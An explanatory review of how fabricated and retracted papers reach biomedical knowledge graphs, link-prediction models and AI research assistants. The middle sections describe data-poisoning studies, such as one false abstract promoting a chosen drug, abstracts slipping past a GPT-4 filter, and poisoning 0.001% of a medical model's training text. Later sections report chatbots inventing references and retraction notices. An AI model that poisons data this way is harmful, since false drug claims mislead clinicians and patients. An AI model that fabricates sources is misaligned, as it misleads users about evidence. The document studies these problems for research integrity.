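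In practice, a reader seldom knows which case applies. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that one mill wrote all three papers, and that otherwise they are independent. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 77%. With ten papers and the same doubt about their origin, it rises to 82%, and more papers can't raise it further unless they also reduce the doubt. INDRA's systematic error rate creates the same kind of ceiling, but there the doubt is about the software instead of the papers.

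None of the four databases includes such a term for the papers in its formula. To set one, someone would need to know how often the papers behind a claim share a false source, which probably varies a great deal between fields. Bachman and colleagues mention attempts to use journals, citations and collaboration networks to predict which findings will replicate. These predictions might eventually supply weights for individual papers.

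### How much repetition is worth

Repetition is still a useful sign that a claim is true. *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research* (Pfeiffer and Hoffmann, 2009) compared published interactions between yeast proteins with the results of high-throughput experiments, which test thousands of possible interactions at once. The study used text mining to collect more than 60,000 statements about more than 30,000 interactions from titles and abstracts, and took about 6,000 statements from two curated databases for comparison.

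An interaction that appears many times in the literature is much more likely to show up in an unrelated test than one that appears once or twice. The high-throughput experiments confirmed up to 40% of the interactions stated more than 50 times, and 8% of those stated fewer than three times. Less than 1% of random pairs would have matched.

The low percentages don't mean that most published interactions are false, because high-throughput experiments can't detect some of the relations that papers describe, such as a protein binding to DNA. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann also think these experiments produce more errors than careful small ones. They chose high-throughput experiments because these test almost all proteins together, so the errors shouldn't depend on how much attention a protein gets.

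The rise from 8% to 40% probably also overstates how well repetition indicates truth. Some of the rarely stated interactions must have been reading errors, which repetition helps to weed out even if it isn't evidence about the experiments themselves. The tests confirmed 46% of statements from the curated databases, compared with 17% of the text-mined ones, although the curated databases also contained fewer relations that the tests can't detect. Strong, easily detected interactions may also be the ones that scientists write about most and that any test is likely to find.

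Pfeiffer and Hoffmann found the reverse pattern when they looked at how often the literature mentioned each protein. The more popular the two proteins were, the less likely the tests were to confirm an interaction between them. For interactions that appeared at least once in the literature, the chance of confirmation was about 50% lower when the proteins were popular. The same trend appeared in the curated data and with each experimental technique.

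Findings in a competitive field may be less reliable for two reasons. First, researchers may be more tempted to adjust their data or statistics until a result looks significant. The study found this effect, but it was small. Second, many groups may test the same idea, and this effect was about ten times as large. If 20 laboratories test a false claim and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get a positive result. That laboratory publishes its result, the others may not, and the database records a false interaction.

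Some of the decline may occur because scientists who study a popular protein closely discover real interactions that happen only under special conditions, which a high-throughput experiment would miss. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann acknowledge that they can't easily separate these interactions from false positives.

Their results also come from yeast research before 2009, where paper mills were probably rare. In recent cancer research, repetition may be a weaker sign that a claim is true than it was for yeast proteins.

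The same number of papers is therefore weaker evidence for a heavily studied gene than for an obscure one. DISEASES partly allows for this by lowering the scores of genes that papers mention with many diseases, and STRING requires more co-mentions to link heavily studied proteins. Open Targets' harmonic sum and INDRA's belief formula don't adjust for it. Such an adjustment would help against paper mills, which seem to prefer well-studied genes.

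## How trained models carry errors into new predictions

A model trained on a false database entry about a drug may not only repeat the error but also recommend the drug for diseases that the false paper never mentioned, because it scores untested drug-disease pairs by how much they resemble recorded ones. In one experiment, researchers added a single false link to a large knowledge graph for each drug they tested, and the share of drugs ranked in the top ten for the chosen disease rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. They designed this as an attack, though, so it doesn't show what ordinary false entries do. Nobody seems to have measured that by training the same model with and without retracted papers.

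### How a false link reaches other diseases

*Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* (2025) describes a prediction rule simple enough to work out by hand. To score a drug for a disease, the rule adds up the similarities between that disease and every disease the drug is already known to treat. One measure of similarity is the number of drugs two diseases share.

Suppose drug A treats asthma, and a fabricated paper adds a link recording it as a treatment for stomach cancer too. If stomach cancer and bowel cancer have six drugs in common, drug A's score for bowel cancer rises by six, although the paper was not about bowel cancer. The false link also gives asthma and stomach cancer one more drug in common, so every other asthma drug's score for stomach cancer rises by one.

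Other models learn their own measure of similarity from the graph. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, introduced a simple one called DistMult. Like other link-prediction models, it represents each node and relation as a list of numbers, or vector. To score a triple (h, r, t), it multiplies the three numbers in each position and adds up the products. *Efficient Non-Sampling Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2021) writes this as a sum over the positions i:

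Score(h, r, t) = Σᵢ hᵢ × rᵢ × tᵢ

Training compares each recorded triple with altered copies, in which a random node replaces the head or the tail, and adjusts the model's parameters to try to make the recorded triple score better by at least 1 point. A triple from a fabricated paper affects the parameters in the same way as any other triple.

Yang and colleagues used vectors of 100 numbers, but this invented example uses vectors of two. The relation "treats" has the vector (1, 0.5). Drug A, the asthma drug, has (0.2, 0.8), drug B, a cancer drug, has (0.6, 0.3), and stomach cancer has (1.0, 0.2). Drug A's score for stomach cancer is therefore 0.2 × 1 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.28.

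Now the fabricated paper adds the triple (drug A, treats, stomach cancer), and training has to raise that score. The quickest way to do this by changing drug A is to add a multiple of rᵢ × tᵢ to each of its numbers. For stomach cancer, these products are 1.0 and 0.1. Adding half of each turns drug A's vector into (0.7, 0.85), with these results:

| Disease | Vector | Drug A before | Drug A after | Drug B |
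|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach cancer | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Bowel cancer | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Asthma | (0.1, 1.0) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Drug A now scores higher than drug B for bowel cancer as well as stomach cancer, because the two cancers have similar vectors. Drug A's score for asthma has changed much less.

In real training, the other vectors move too. The vector for stomach cancer shifts towards drug A's, which raises the scores of other asthma drugs for stomach cancer, as in the simpler rule. Drug A's true links limit the effect of the false one, because its vector has to fit them all. One false link therefore moves the vector much less if drug A has fifty true links than if it has only one or two. This means a single error is likely to affect rarely studied drugs most.

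DistMult is unaffected when text-mining software reverses which protein acts on the other. It multiplies the same three numbers whichever protein comes first, so (protein A, activates, protein B) and (protein B, activates, protein A) always get the same score. A model that can represent direction would learn the reversed relationship.

### How a unit error reaches similar molecules

If somebody confuses nanomolar with micromolar, the recorded potency is off by a factor of 1,000, or three units on the logarithmic scale. A drug-target model carries this error into its predictions for similar molecules because it predicts that they bind to the same protein with similar strength.

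The simplest predictor of this kind takes an average of the values for known molecules, giving more weight to those that most resemble the new one. Suppose that a new molecule has three known relatives:

| Known molecule | Similarity to the new one | True potency (log scale) | Recorded potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Q | 0.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| R | 0.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

With the true values, the predicted potency is (0.9 × 7.3 + 0.6 × 7.1 + 0.5 × 6.9) / 2.0 = 7.14, or about 72 nanomolar. With the wrong value for P, the prediction drops to 5.79, or about 1,600 nanomolar. A team looking for molecules that work below 1,000 nanomolar would discard this molecule.

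P has 45% of the total weight, so its three-unit error shifts the prediction by 1.35 units. If the new molecule had thirty equally similar relatives, the same mistake would shift the prediction by only 0.1 units. Unit errors therefore do the most damage in new families of molecules, where chemists have few other measurements and rely most on predictions.

The effect of a wrong value is harder to predict in a neural network than in a simple average. Many networks learn by reducing the sum of their squared errors. A value that is three units off adds 9 to this sum, as much as 36 errors of half a unit, so training pushes the network strongly towards fitting the wrong value. A large network might memorise the value for that one molecule, with little effect on its predictions for related molecules, while a smaller one might have to lower its predictions for the whole family.

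An error that makes a weak molecule look strong is easier to catch than one that makes a strong molecule look weak. In the first case, chemists may test the molecule's relatives and find that they don't work, which wastes money but can expose the mistake. In the second, they probably won't test the relatives, so nobody will notice the mistake.

### Adding one false link to a graph built from 3.8 million papers

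Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, tested whether somebody could promote a drug by planting a false claim in the literature. They built a knowledge graph from the abstracts of 3,818,528 medical papers, using the same method used to build the text-mined collection GNBR. The graph contained 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes.

The researchers took the 80 drugs that appear most often in medical abstracts and paired each with five random diseases. For each of the 400 pairs, they added one false link between the drug and the disease, then checked where the drug ranked among all drugs for that disease. Before the change, the drug ranked first in 0.3% of cases and in the top ten in 1.9%. Afterwards, it ranked first in 48.2% and in the top ten in 64.3%.

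Yang, Xu and colleagues tried three link-prediction models. DistMult and the related model ComplEx reacted more strongly to a new link than ConvE, which runs the vectors through a neural network. The researchers attribute this to nodes and links in ConvE largely sharing the same adjustable numbers. A new link can't change those numbers much without spoiling the fit to all the other links.

The 64.3% shows how readily the models reproduce a false link, but not how far the error spreads to other predictions, because the models had to predict the same false link that was in the graph. A scientist looking for new uses of old drugs would normally remove links already recorded there from the results. More than a third of the drugs stayed out of the top ten even though the graph linked them directly to the disease.

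Another experiment in the study comes closer to measuring how errors spread. The false claim could connect any two nodes near the drug or the disease. In the paper's example, it links the drug pregabalin to the protein elastin, and the disease is pterygia, growths on the surface of the eye. The researchers chose the links for their plausibility and their estimated effect on the ranking. They report that one false abstract was enough to move 71.3% of drug-disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

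They also tested a filter that removes implausible-looking links. The drugs still rose substantially in the rankings on its low and medium settings. The strict setting made the attack much less effective, but also removed many true links and made the graph's predictions worse. A different filter used the language model GPT-4 to judge the abstracts, and 78.2% of the false abstracts passed even its strict setting.

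Larger graphs with more types of node were harder to manipulate, although the attack still worked against weak filters when the researchers enlarged their graph to 120,000 nodes with data from PrimeKG. A graph built from preprints, papers posted online before peer review, was easier to manipulate than one of the same size built from reviewed papers. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones, as the DistMult example would suggest.

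### Why a planned attack differs from ordinary fraud

These percentages come from deliberate attacks, so they don't estimate how many predictions are wrong because of fraud. An attacker picks one drug, looks for the link that will raise its ranking most, and then measures that ranking. Paper mills have no reason to care how their papers affect a link-prediction model, so most of their false claims will change rankings much less than links chosen to do so.

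Many mill papers are also about well-studied genes, which already have so many true links that one more link has a limited effect. Some of the papers' claims will match links already in the graph from genuine papers, and adding these duplicates doesn't change a simple knowledge graph.

But ordinary fraud could also do more damage than the attack in some fields. Yang, Xu and colleagues added one false link in most of their tests and never reported results for more than about ten, while paper mills have produced hundreds of papers on microRNAs in a few cancers. Many false links that point the same way can move a vector that no single link could. The 400 drug-disease pairs involved only common drugs, which are the hardest to promote.

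To measure the harm from ordinary fraud, researchers would have to use existing false papers and check all of a model's predictions, not just those for a promoted drug.

### Why genes with many links rank highly

A false link can also raise a gene's ranking for diseases unrelated to that link. Link-prediction models tend to give high scores to nodes with many links, so each extra link may move a gene up the list for every disease.

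In *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021) trained a model on Hetionet, a graph of about 47,000 nodes and 2.2 million links, to rank genes for each of the graph's 137 diseases. Hetionet's gene-disease links come from sources such as DISEASES and DisGeNET. A gene's score closely followed its number of links, regardless of the disease. For rare diseases, the model placed many well-connected genes above genes whose association with the disease was in the training data.

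They found the same pattern with four other models, including DistMult, and in two other graphs, though it was weaker in one of them. The pattern also appeared when models predicted which proteins a drug binds, which proteins interact and which drugs treat a disease.

Well-studied genes tend to be involved in more diseases, so a correlation between a gene's number of links and its score isn't necessarily a mistake. To test whether the number of links alone affects the score, the researchers chose TRG, a gene with only one link in the graph. The model ranked it last of all genes for both breast cancer and a rare eye disease. They gave it random links with no biological meaning and retrained the model. With enough of these links, TRG moved from the bottom of both lists to near the top.

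They also tried the reverse with UBC, a gene for a protein that cells use to mark other proteins for destruction. UBC has more than 9,000 links in Hetionet, nearly ten times as many as the next gene, but only one is to a disease. The model still ranked it in the top 100 for all 137 diseases. When the researchers redirected UBC's links to random nodes of the same type, its ranking rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect this was because some of the new links led to other well-connected nodes.

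UBC ranked lower in a different graph, where several other genes had about as many links. It ranked 232nd for breast cancer instead of 60th, and 3,329th for the eye disease instead of 23rd. The biology hadn't changed, so the drop came from how people had assembled the graphs.

Paper mills may distort a graph in a way that checking individual predictions won't reveal. If ten fabricated papers link gene X to stomach cancer, a graph that merges duplicates gains one link. If a mill uses its template to link gene X to ten different cancers, the graph gains ten links, and gene X may also rise in the rankings for other diseases, such as asthma. Text-mining errors could have the same effect, because a misread sentence adds to the degree of both nodes. The random links that Bonner and colleagues added resemble such errors fairly well, but they added them all to one gene, while real errors fall on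 many genes and may partly cancel out.

Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, worked out how much of a prediction can come from degree alone. They repeatedly picked two links in a network and swapped their ends, so that every node kept its number of links but lost its original partners. The fraction of scrambled networks in which two nodes are connected is the probability that they would be linked if only degree mattered. For nodes with u and v links in a network with m links altogether, this is approximately:

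P = uv / √[(uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²]

In a network of 10,000 gene-disease links, a gene with 100 links has a probability of about 0.90 of being linked to a disease with 200 links, compared with 0.04 for a gene with two links. If two false papers link the second gene to other diseases, its probability doubles to 0.08, although neither paper is about this disease.

Zietz and colleagues found that degree, the number of links a node has, often accounts for most of a method's success at predicting links in the same network. Degree was much less useful for predicting the results of high-throughput experiments. In networks built from papers, a gene's degree partly measures how much attention researchers have given it.

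Other researchers published experiments in 2024 that tested how much models use the meaning of links. In GNBR and Hetionet, they replaced the types of most links with random ones, so that "inhibits" might become "activates". They kept the type they wanted to predict, which connects a drug to a disease it treats. They then repeated the test after removing three quarters of the links, mainly those between the best-connected nodes. The table shows how much worse the predictions became when the link types were scrambled.

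| Graph and model | Full graph | After removing links between well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GNBR, TransE | 16% | 30% |
| GNBR, RotatE | 2% | 22% |
| GNBR, DistMult | 5% | 84% |
| Hetionet, TransE | 34% | 75% |
| Hetionet, RotatE | 23% | 60% |
| Hetionet, DistMult | 30% | 67% |

On the full GNBR graph, RotatE did almost as well with scrambled link types as with the real ones. The models depended far more on the types after the researchers removed most of the best-connected nodes' links. Those nodes are probably the main reason for the change, rather than the general loss of information from removing three quarters of the graph. When the researchers removed the same number of links at random, scrambling the types did much less additional harm with TransE and RotatE.

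If a model makes little use of link types, its predictions will be about the same whether text-mining software wrongly records "activates" instead of "inhibits" or a curator records the correct type. But a link that shouldn't exist at all will still affect them.

Some systems deliberately favour well-connected nodes. *MolBioKG* (2026) connects new molecules to a knowledge graph by finding known molecules with similar structures. One of its methods multiplies each similarity by 1 + log(1 + the number of recorded biological links). A known molecule with a similarity of 0.7 and nine links ranks above one with a similarity of 0.8 and none. This weighting makes sense if the links are real, since a molecule with no recorded biology can't help predict the biology of a new one. But false links would also raise a molecule's rank, making it more likely to be used in predictions about new molecules.

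### Papers from predatory journals in two medical tools

The experiments described so far used links that researchers had invented or scrambled. *Predatory Medicine* looked in the output of two tools for real papers from predatory journals, which charge authors to publish and do little or no peer review. It found 47,051 such papers in PubMed.

A paper in a predatory journal may be honest. Inexperienced researchers sometimes publish there because they need publications and don't know the journal's reputation. Predatory journals also have no agreed definition, so the study relied on existing lists. It counted how much poorly checked work reaches the tools, but the share of false findings in that work is unknown.

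One of the tools, mediKanren, suggests existing drugs for patients, including people with rare or undiagnosed diseases. It follows chains of recorded relations in SemMedDB and several knowledge graphs rather than learning from examples. The researchers chose 25 topics, such as malaria and the cancer drug imatinib, and gave mediKanren up to 200 SemMedDB entries on each, half of them from predatory journals. For every topic, they found queries that returned predatory papers. For example, a search for what imatinib treats returned five predatory papers and three others.

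These results are weak evidence about normal use, because predatory papers made up half of the input. They account for about 0.26% of the entries in the full SemMedDB table, and between 0.03% and 1.3% in the four knowledge graphs that a newer version of mediKanren uses. The study also found predatory papers in the newer version's output when the software used the complete graphs, but the study ran only a few sample queries and didn't report how often this happened.

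The other tool, CancerMine, uses text mining to list genes that cause cancer or protect against it. Of the 35,623 papers behind its entries, 1,637 (4.6%) came from predatory journals, and this count didn't depend on a specially prepared sample. The papers were unevenly spread:

| Claim in CancerMine | Papers | From predatory journals |
|---|---|---|
| MYCN drives neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer | 164 | 33 |
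| TFF1 protects against stomach cancer | 16 | 4 |
| KRAS promotes bowel cancer | 167 | 9 |
| ALK drives small cell lung cancer | 1 | 1 |

The first claim has the most predatory papers, but removing them would barely weaken it because 131 other papers support it. The claim about ALK would disappear without its predatory papers. A model trained on CancerMine's list without the paper counts would treat the two claims alike.

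The study shows that predatory papers reach the output of these tools, but it didn't examine how they affect a model's training or predictions. A mediKanren user can at least see the papers behind each step and decide whether to trust them. But DistMult calculates its score for a drug and a disease from vectors learned from thousands of triples, and the score doesn't show which papers those triples came from.

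### The missing comparison

Researchers could measure the effect of retracted papers directly by training a model on a knowledge graph, retraining it without every link that depends on a retracted paper, and comparing the predictions. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) counted about 12,229 retracted papers in a collection of text used to train language models, but that count doesn't measure their effect on a model.

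The closest experiment comes from outside biology. *HeRE* (2026) trained the same link-prediction model on different versions of a general knowledge graph in Hebrew. One version left out doubtful links, and another left out the same number of links at random. On a standard measure of how highly a model ranks correct answers, the model trained without the doubtful links scored 24% higher than the one trained with random links removed. However, the model trained on the full graph scored highest, because the extra links helped more than the errors hurt.

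The random removal is essential because if a biologist removed only the links from retracted papers and the predictions got worse, she couldn't tell whether the papers had been useful or the model needed more data. She would also have to train each version several times, since a model's rankings can change somewhat between training runs. Reactome has so few retracted references that these random changes might be larger than the effect of removing them. The microRNA databases, where retracted papers are more common, would be a better place to start.

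*Learning to Denoise Biomedical Knowledge Graph for Robust Molecular Interaction Prediction* (2023) introduced BioKDN, a model that learns which links in a knowledge graph to rely on when it predicts how drugs interact with proteins or with each other. It outperformed several other models, including on graphs to which the researchers had deliberately added errors. But BioKDN discounts links that don't help with its predictions, and the researchers left the removal of factually false links to future work. It might therefore rely on a fabricated finding that fits well with the rest of the graph.

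Laboratories have begun to connect these predictions to experiments. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) describes a robotic system that designs biology experiments and can choose existing drugs to test against a disease. It first selects genes or proteins that the literature connects with the disease. It then looks up drugs that act on them, or uses three neural networks to predict new ones from a knowledge graph. A predicted drug qualifies only if at least two of the networks rank it highly, and the system removes any drug-protein link that the graph already contains.

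These checks reduce random mistakes by a single network. But if all three networks learned from the same graph, they could agree because of the same false link. Removing recorded links from the list of predictions would remove that false link, but not the other predictions it had influenced. And if a fabricated paper led the system to select gene X for stomach cancer, all three networks would search for drugs against the wrong target. The experiment might expose the error if the chosen drug had no effect on stomach cancer cells.

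## Retracted papers in language models and AI research assistants

Researchers can ask a language model, unlike a link-prediction model, whether it relied on a retracted paper. In a 2026 test on well-known retracted papers, three language models without internet access wrongly described more than 80% of the papers as not retracted. AI tools that search for papers can check whether a paper has been retracted, but many don't. In a comparison of nine free tools, all nine included some retracted papers in their topic overviews without a warning.

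### Training text and search

A retracted paper can affect a language model's answers if it was in the model's training text. Training on a fabricated paper linking gene X to stomach cancer makes the model slightly more likely to repeat that claim. The model doesn't store the paper as a separate record, so there is no entry to delete when the journal retracts it. A retraction notice published after training has no effect on the model. An earlier notice may be in the training text, but it is often a separate short document, and the model has to connect it with the paper's claims.

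Some training text comes directly from publishers. In 2024 Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a $10 million deal that gave Microsoft access to nearly 3,000 journals for training AI. Informa did not publicly describe any step to exclude retracted papers. Wiley has made similar agreements, after retracting thousands of suspected paper-mill articles from Hindawi's journals. Publishers usually keep retracted papers in their archives with a notice attached, so a copy of a whole archive would include those papers.

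Retracted papers can also reach an answer through a search run when somebody asks a question. Many AI tools look for relevant papers on the web or in their own collection, then pass the text to a language model, which writes the answer. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A retraction could take effect immediately if the tool checked each paper against a current list of retractions before using it. Without that check, the tool will use whatever copy it finds.

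In *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, the library of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, reports how three AI research assistants handled a retracted paper. The paper claimed that the drug tamoxifen suppresses the spread of some breast cancers to the brain. The journal had retracted it in May 2025, and both PubMed and the publisher's website showed a clear warning. SciSpace supplied what seemed to be the original PDF, and when the librarians asked its chatbot whether the paper was retracted, it replied that the paper did not discuss this. Consensus listed the paper without a warning but linked to the publisher's page, which had one. Elicit's summary didn't mention the retraction, although the full text it displayed contained the word "RETRACTED" throughout.

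### What offline models know about retractions

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether three open-weight models could identify retracted articles from their training alone. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them offline.

The test included 161 retracted articles that had attracted unusual attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The training data was therefore much more likely to cover these retractions than a typical one. Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract of each article, and asked whether it had been retracted, why, and what was in the retraction notice.

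| Model | Recognised as retracted, out of 161 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 | 12% |

The correct answers were not lucky guesses. All three models recognised the same 14 articles as retracted, and independent guesses at these rates would have produced fewer than one such match. But all three missed 125 others, and the explanations that came with correct answers were usually vague or wrong. When a model missed a retraction, its explanation was often that the title and abstract didn't mention one, which suggests it had only checked the prompt for a label.

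The models usually noticed such a label when there was one. Thelwall also tested articles from eight journals of the publisher MDPI. Three of the articles turned out to be retracted and had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When given the full text, the models identified these articles as retracted in eight of nine cases.

The models wrongly called some of the other 34,070 MDPI articles retracted, 28 times when they had only the title and abstract and 55 times when they had the full text. Nearly half of the full-text runs gave no usable answer. Among the rest, about one answer in 900 was a false claim of retraction. Some of these claims included an elaborate invented notice, one of which alleged that the authors had copied text, equations and figures.

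This error rate is low partly because the models almost always answered no, but it is still too high for screening a large collection. Suppose a scientist gave a model the titles and abstracts of 100,000 biomedical papers. About 60 would be retracted, given the overall retraction rate of about 0.06%. A model that flagged 15% of these would find nine. It would also wrongly flag about 57 other papers at the error rate in Thelwall's test, so most of its flags would be false. It would probably find fewer than nine, because most retracted papers are less famous than the ones in the test.

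The models were no better at identifying which papers deserve to be retracted. When Thelwall asked whether the MDPI articles contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma's answer was yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and GPT OSS's was yes for 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found only two with plausible errors, both too complex for him to be sure.

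These results don't apply to chatbots that can search the web, since they can look up whether a paper has been retracted. Newer models may remember more retractions. All the models and tools in this section date from 2025 or earlier.

### Repeating retracted claims

Even without information about a retraction, a model may avoid repeating the paper's claims, for example because later research contradicted them. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small version of the model behind ChatGPT. They took 61 claims from well-known retracted articles, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true.

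About two-thirds of the answers were that the claim was true, partly true or consistent with research. For 12 of the claims, all ten answers were that it was true. The model endorsed a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah, although the only fossil supporting it was a forgery and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. Most of the other claims are harder to judge, because a retraction removes the evidence for a claim without proving it false. Some of the model's positive answers may therefore have been right.

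The model gave more cautious answers on some health topics, consistently calling five of the claims untrue or unproven. Three of these were about Covid-19. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that either its training data covered these topics extensively or it had special safeguards for them. Neither would be likely to apply to a claim about gene X and stomach cancer. The training cutoff explains little, since journals retracted only three of the 61 articles after that date.

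The same team asked the model 30 times to rate the quality of each of 217 articles that had been retracted or had raised other concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles received an average score between 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. The researchers also submitted two retraction notices by mistake in place of abstracts, and these scored about 1. This suggests that the model can take a retraction into account when the prompt mentions it, but the notices may also have scored low because they contain no research to rate.

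### How much false text is enough

Retracted papers could influence a language model even though they are a small part of the literature. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation and found that the model became more likely to produce harmful medical statements.

The researchers concentrated the false text on topics they had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm ordinary retracted papers do. The deliberate attack on a knowledge graph has the same limitation.

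Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that compares the medical statements in a model's answers with the relations in a biomedical knowledge graph. It caught about 92% of the harmful content. But this works only if the graph is right. If the graph was built from a database that contains the fabricated link between gene X and stomach cancer, an answer that repeats the claim would pass the check. A true statement missing from the graph could fail it.

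### Chatbots asked about retracted papers

In May 2025, the *Journal of Advanced Research* published one of the first tests of whether ChatGPT uses retracted papers in its answers. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his team asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three of those.

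Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) then ran a larger test in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, turning the conclusion of each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells into a question. For example, they asked which study had concluded that particles from stem cells, carrying extra miR-34a, a microRNA, might help treat a type of brain cancer. The correct answer was the retracted paper, so a good chatbot would find it and warn that it had been retracted.

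| Chatbot | Used a retracted paper | Recognised the retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 of 93 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1 of 93 | 0 | 82 |

ChatGPT recognised the retraction in about 62% of the cases where it used a retracted paper, and Grok in about 46%. (In one place, the article gives the number of these cases for Grok as 53 instead of 69, which would raise its share to 60%.) DeepSeek invented sources instead, so it almost never used a retracted paper. A test that only counted citations of retracted papers would have made it look like the safest of the three.

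In one test, chatbots did not wrongly call any of 20 unretracted papers retracted. Chatbots did make this mistake when Konradin Metze and his colleagues gave 21 of them a list of 132 references and asked which were retracted. Many of the papers were by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. The list contained 50 of his retracted papers, 50 of his papers that journals had not retracted, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes.

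The chatbots seem to have associated Boldt's name with retractions without distinguishing his retracted papers from his others. Thelwall's prompts left out author names, which may be one reason the models he tested made so few false claims.

Metze's team questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, and the chatbots now described some papers as "worth double-checking" or likely to be retracted. Metze considers such answers useless in practice, since the user still has to look up each paper.

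### Research assistants that search for papers

AI research assistants search scientific papers and summarise what they find. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review tested four AI tools advertised for research by asking them questions based on the 21 retracted papers in Gu's study. None of their answers mentioned a retraction. The table shows how many of the papers each tool cited and what the companies said about checking for retractions.

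| Tool | Retracted papers cited, out of 21 | Company's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 | Until recently it lacked good retraction data, and it now combines several sources |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | It does not automatically detect or remove retracted papers |
| Perplexity | 11 | It does not claim to be completely accurate |
| Elicit | 5 | It removes papers that the research catalogue OpenAlex marks as retracted, and is still gathering other sources |

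By August, after Consensus had added the new data, it cited only five of the same papers. This change didn't require training the language model on retractions. But evidently the company's sources were still incomplete, or the software missed some matches.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues compared nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. One was about microRNAs as markers of ovarian cancer, and another linked a protein in the brain to memory loss. For each article, the researchers asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article. They then asked whether the article had been retracted, and why.

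ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 articles. Claude did so for seven, and the three specialised research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, for none. In overviews and lists of relevant papers, the number of retracted articles that appeared without a warning ranged from two for Microsoft Copilot to eight for SciSpace. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that specialised tools may do worse because several rely on their own databases and don't regularly update them with new retractions.

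Fifteen articles are too few to rank the tools reliably. A tool could also do well on the first two questions by failing to find the retracted article at all. The researchers later added a comparison with unretracted articles, which the tools found in up to 90% of cases, but they used newer versions of the tools for it. When describing earlier research, they also write that ChatGPT used retracted papers without saying so in more than 70% of Gu's prompts, which doesn't fit the five cases out of 21 in the press report.

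### Where the warning gets lost

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tried to find out why the same tool warns about one retracted paper and not another. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay compared a famous retracted paper about mentoring in science with one that a journal had retracted quietly.

Ai2 ScholarQA described the criticisms and retraction of the famous paper, but summarised the obscure one without a warning. Tay thinks the tool relied on what other articles said about the famous paper, and no article had discussed the obscure paper's retraction. Another assistant, Undermind, warned about the obscure paper but not the famous one, apparently because only its record of the obscure paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. OpenAI's and Google's "deep research" tools, which search the general web, found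 both retractions.

A retraction warning can also disappear after the search. The assistant scite labelled the famous paper as retracted in its search results, but its chatbot summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction. An assistant has to pass the label to the language model along with the text, and the model has to include it in the answer. Tay notes that the assistants attached to Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of papers, avoid the problem by leaving out retracted papers.

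That doesn't protect people who upload a paper. Tay gave several chatbots and research assistants a PDF of a retracted paper and asked for a summary. None of their responses included a warning, even when he used a version with a large "RETRACTED" stamp. Thelwall's models usually detected the word in a title, but he had asked them directly about retraction, which scientists who want a summary are unlikely to do.

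### AI systems that propose experiments

These tests covered chatbots and literature assistants, where a user can at least open the cited paper. An AI system that proposes drug targets may use papers only as a first step and show the scientist just a list of genes. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) points out that public descriptions of "AI scientist" systems, which generate hypotheses and plan experiments, do not yet treat retraction status as something to evaluate. It proposes adding retraction status to the scores researchers use to compare these systems.

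Chauhan also argues that these systems can exaggerate weak evidence at each of three stages. The search is biased towards papers with positive results, the language model turns them into a confident summary, and an automated reviewer favours the most fluent and novel ideas. Chauhan gives the stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which combine to exaggerate the evidence by a factor of about 2.18. Chauhan chose these multipliers after looking at studies of publication bias and of language models, and nobody has measured them in a working AI scientist.

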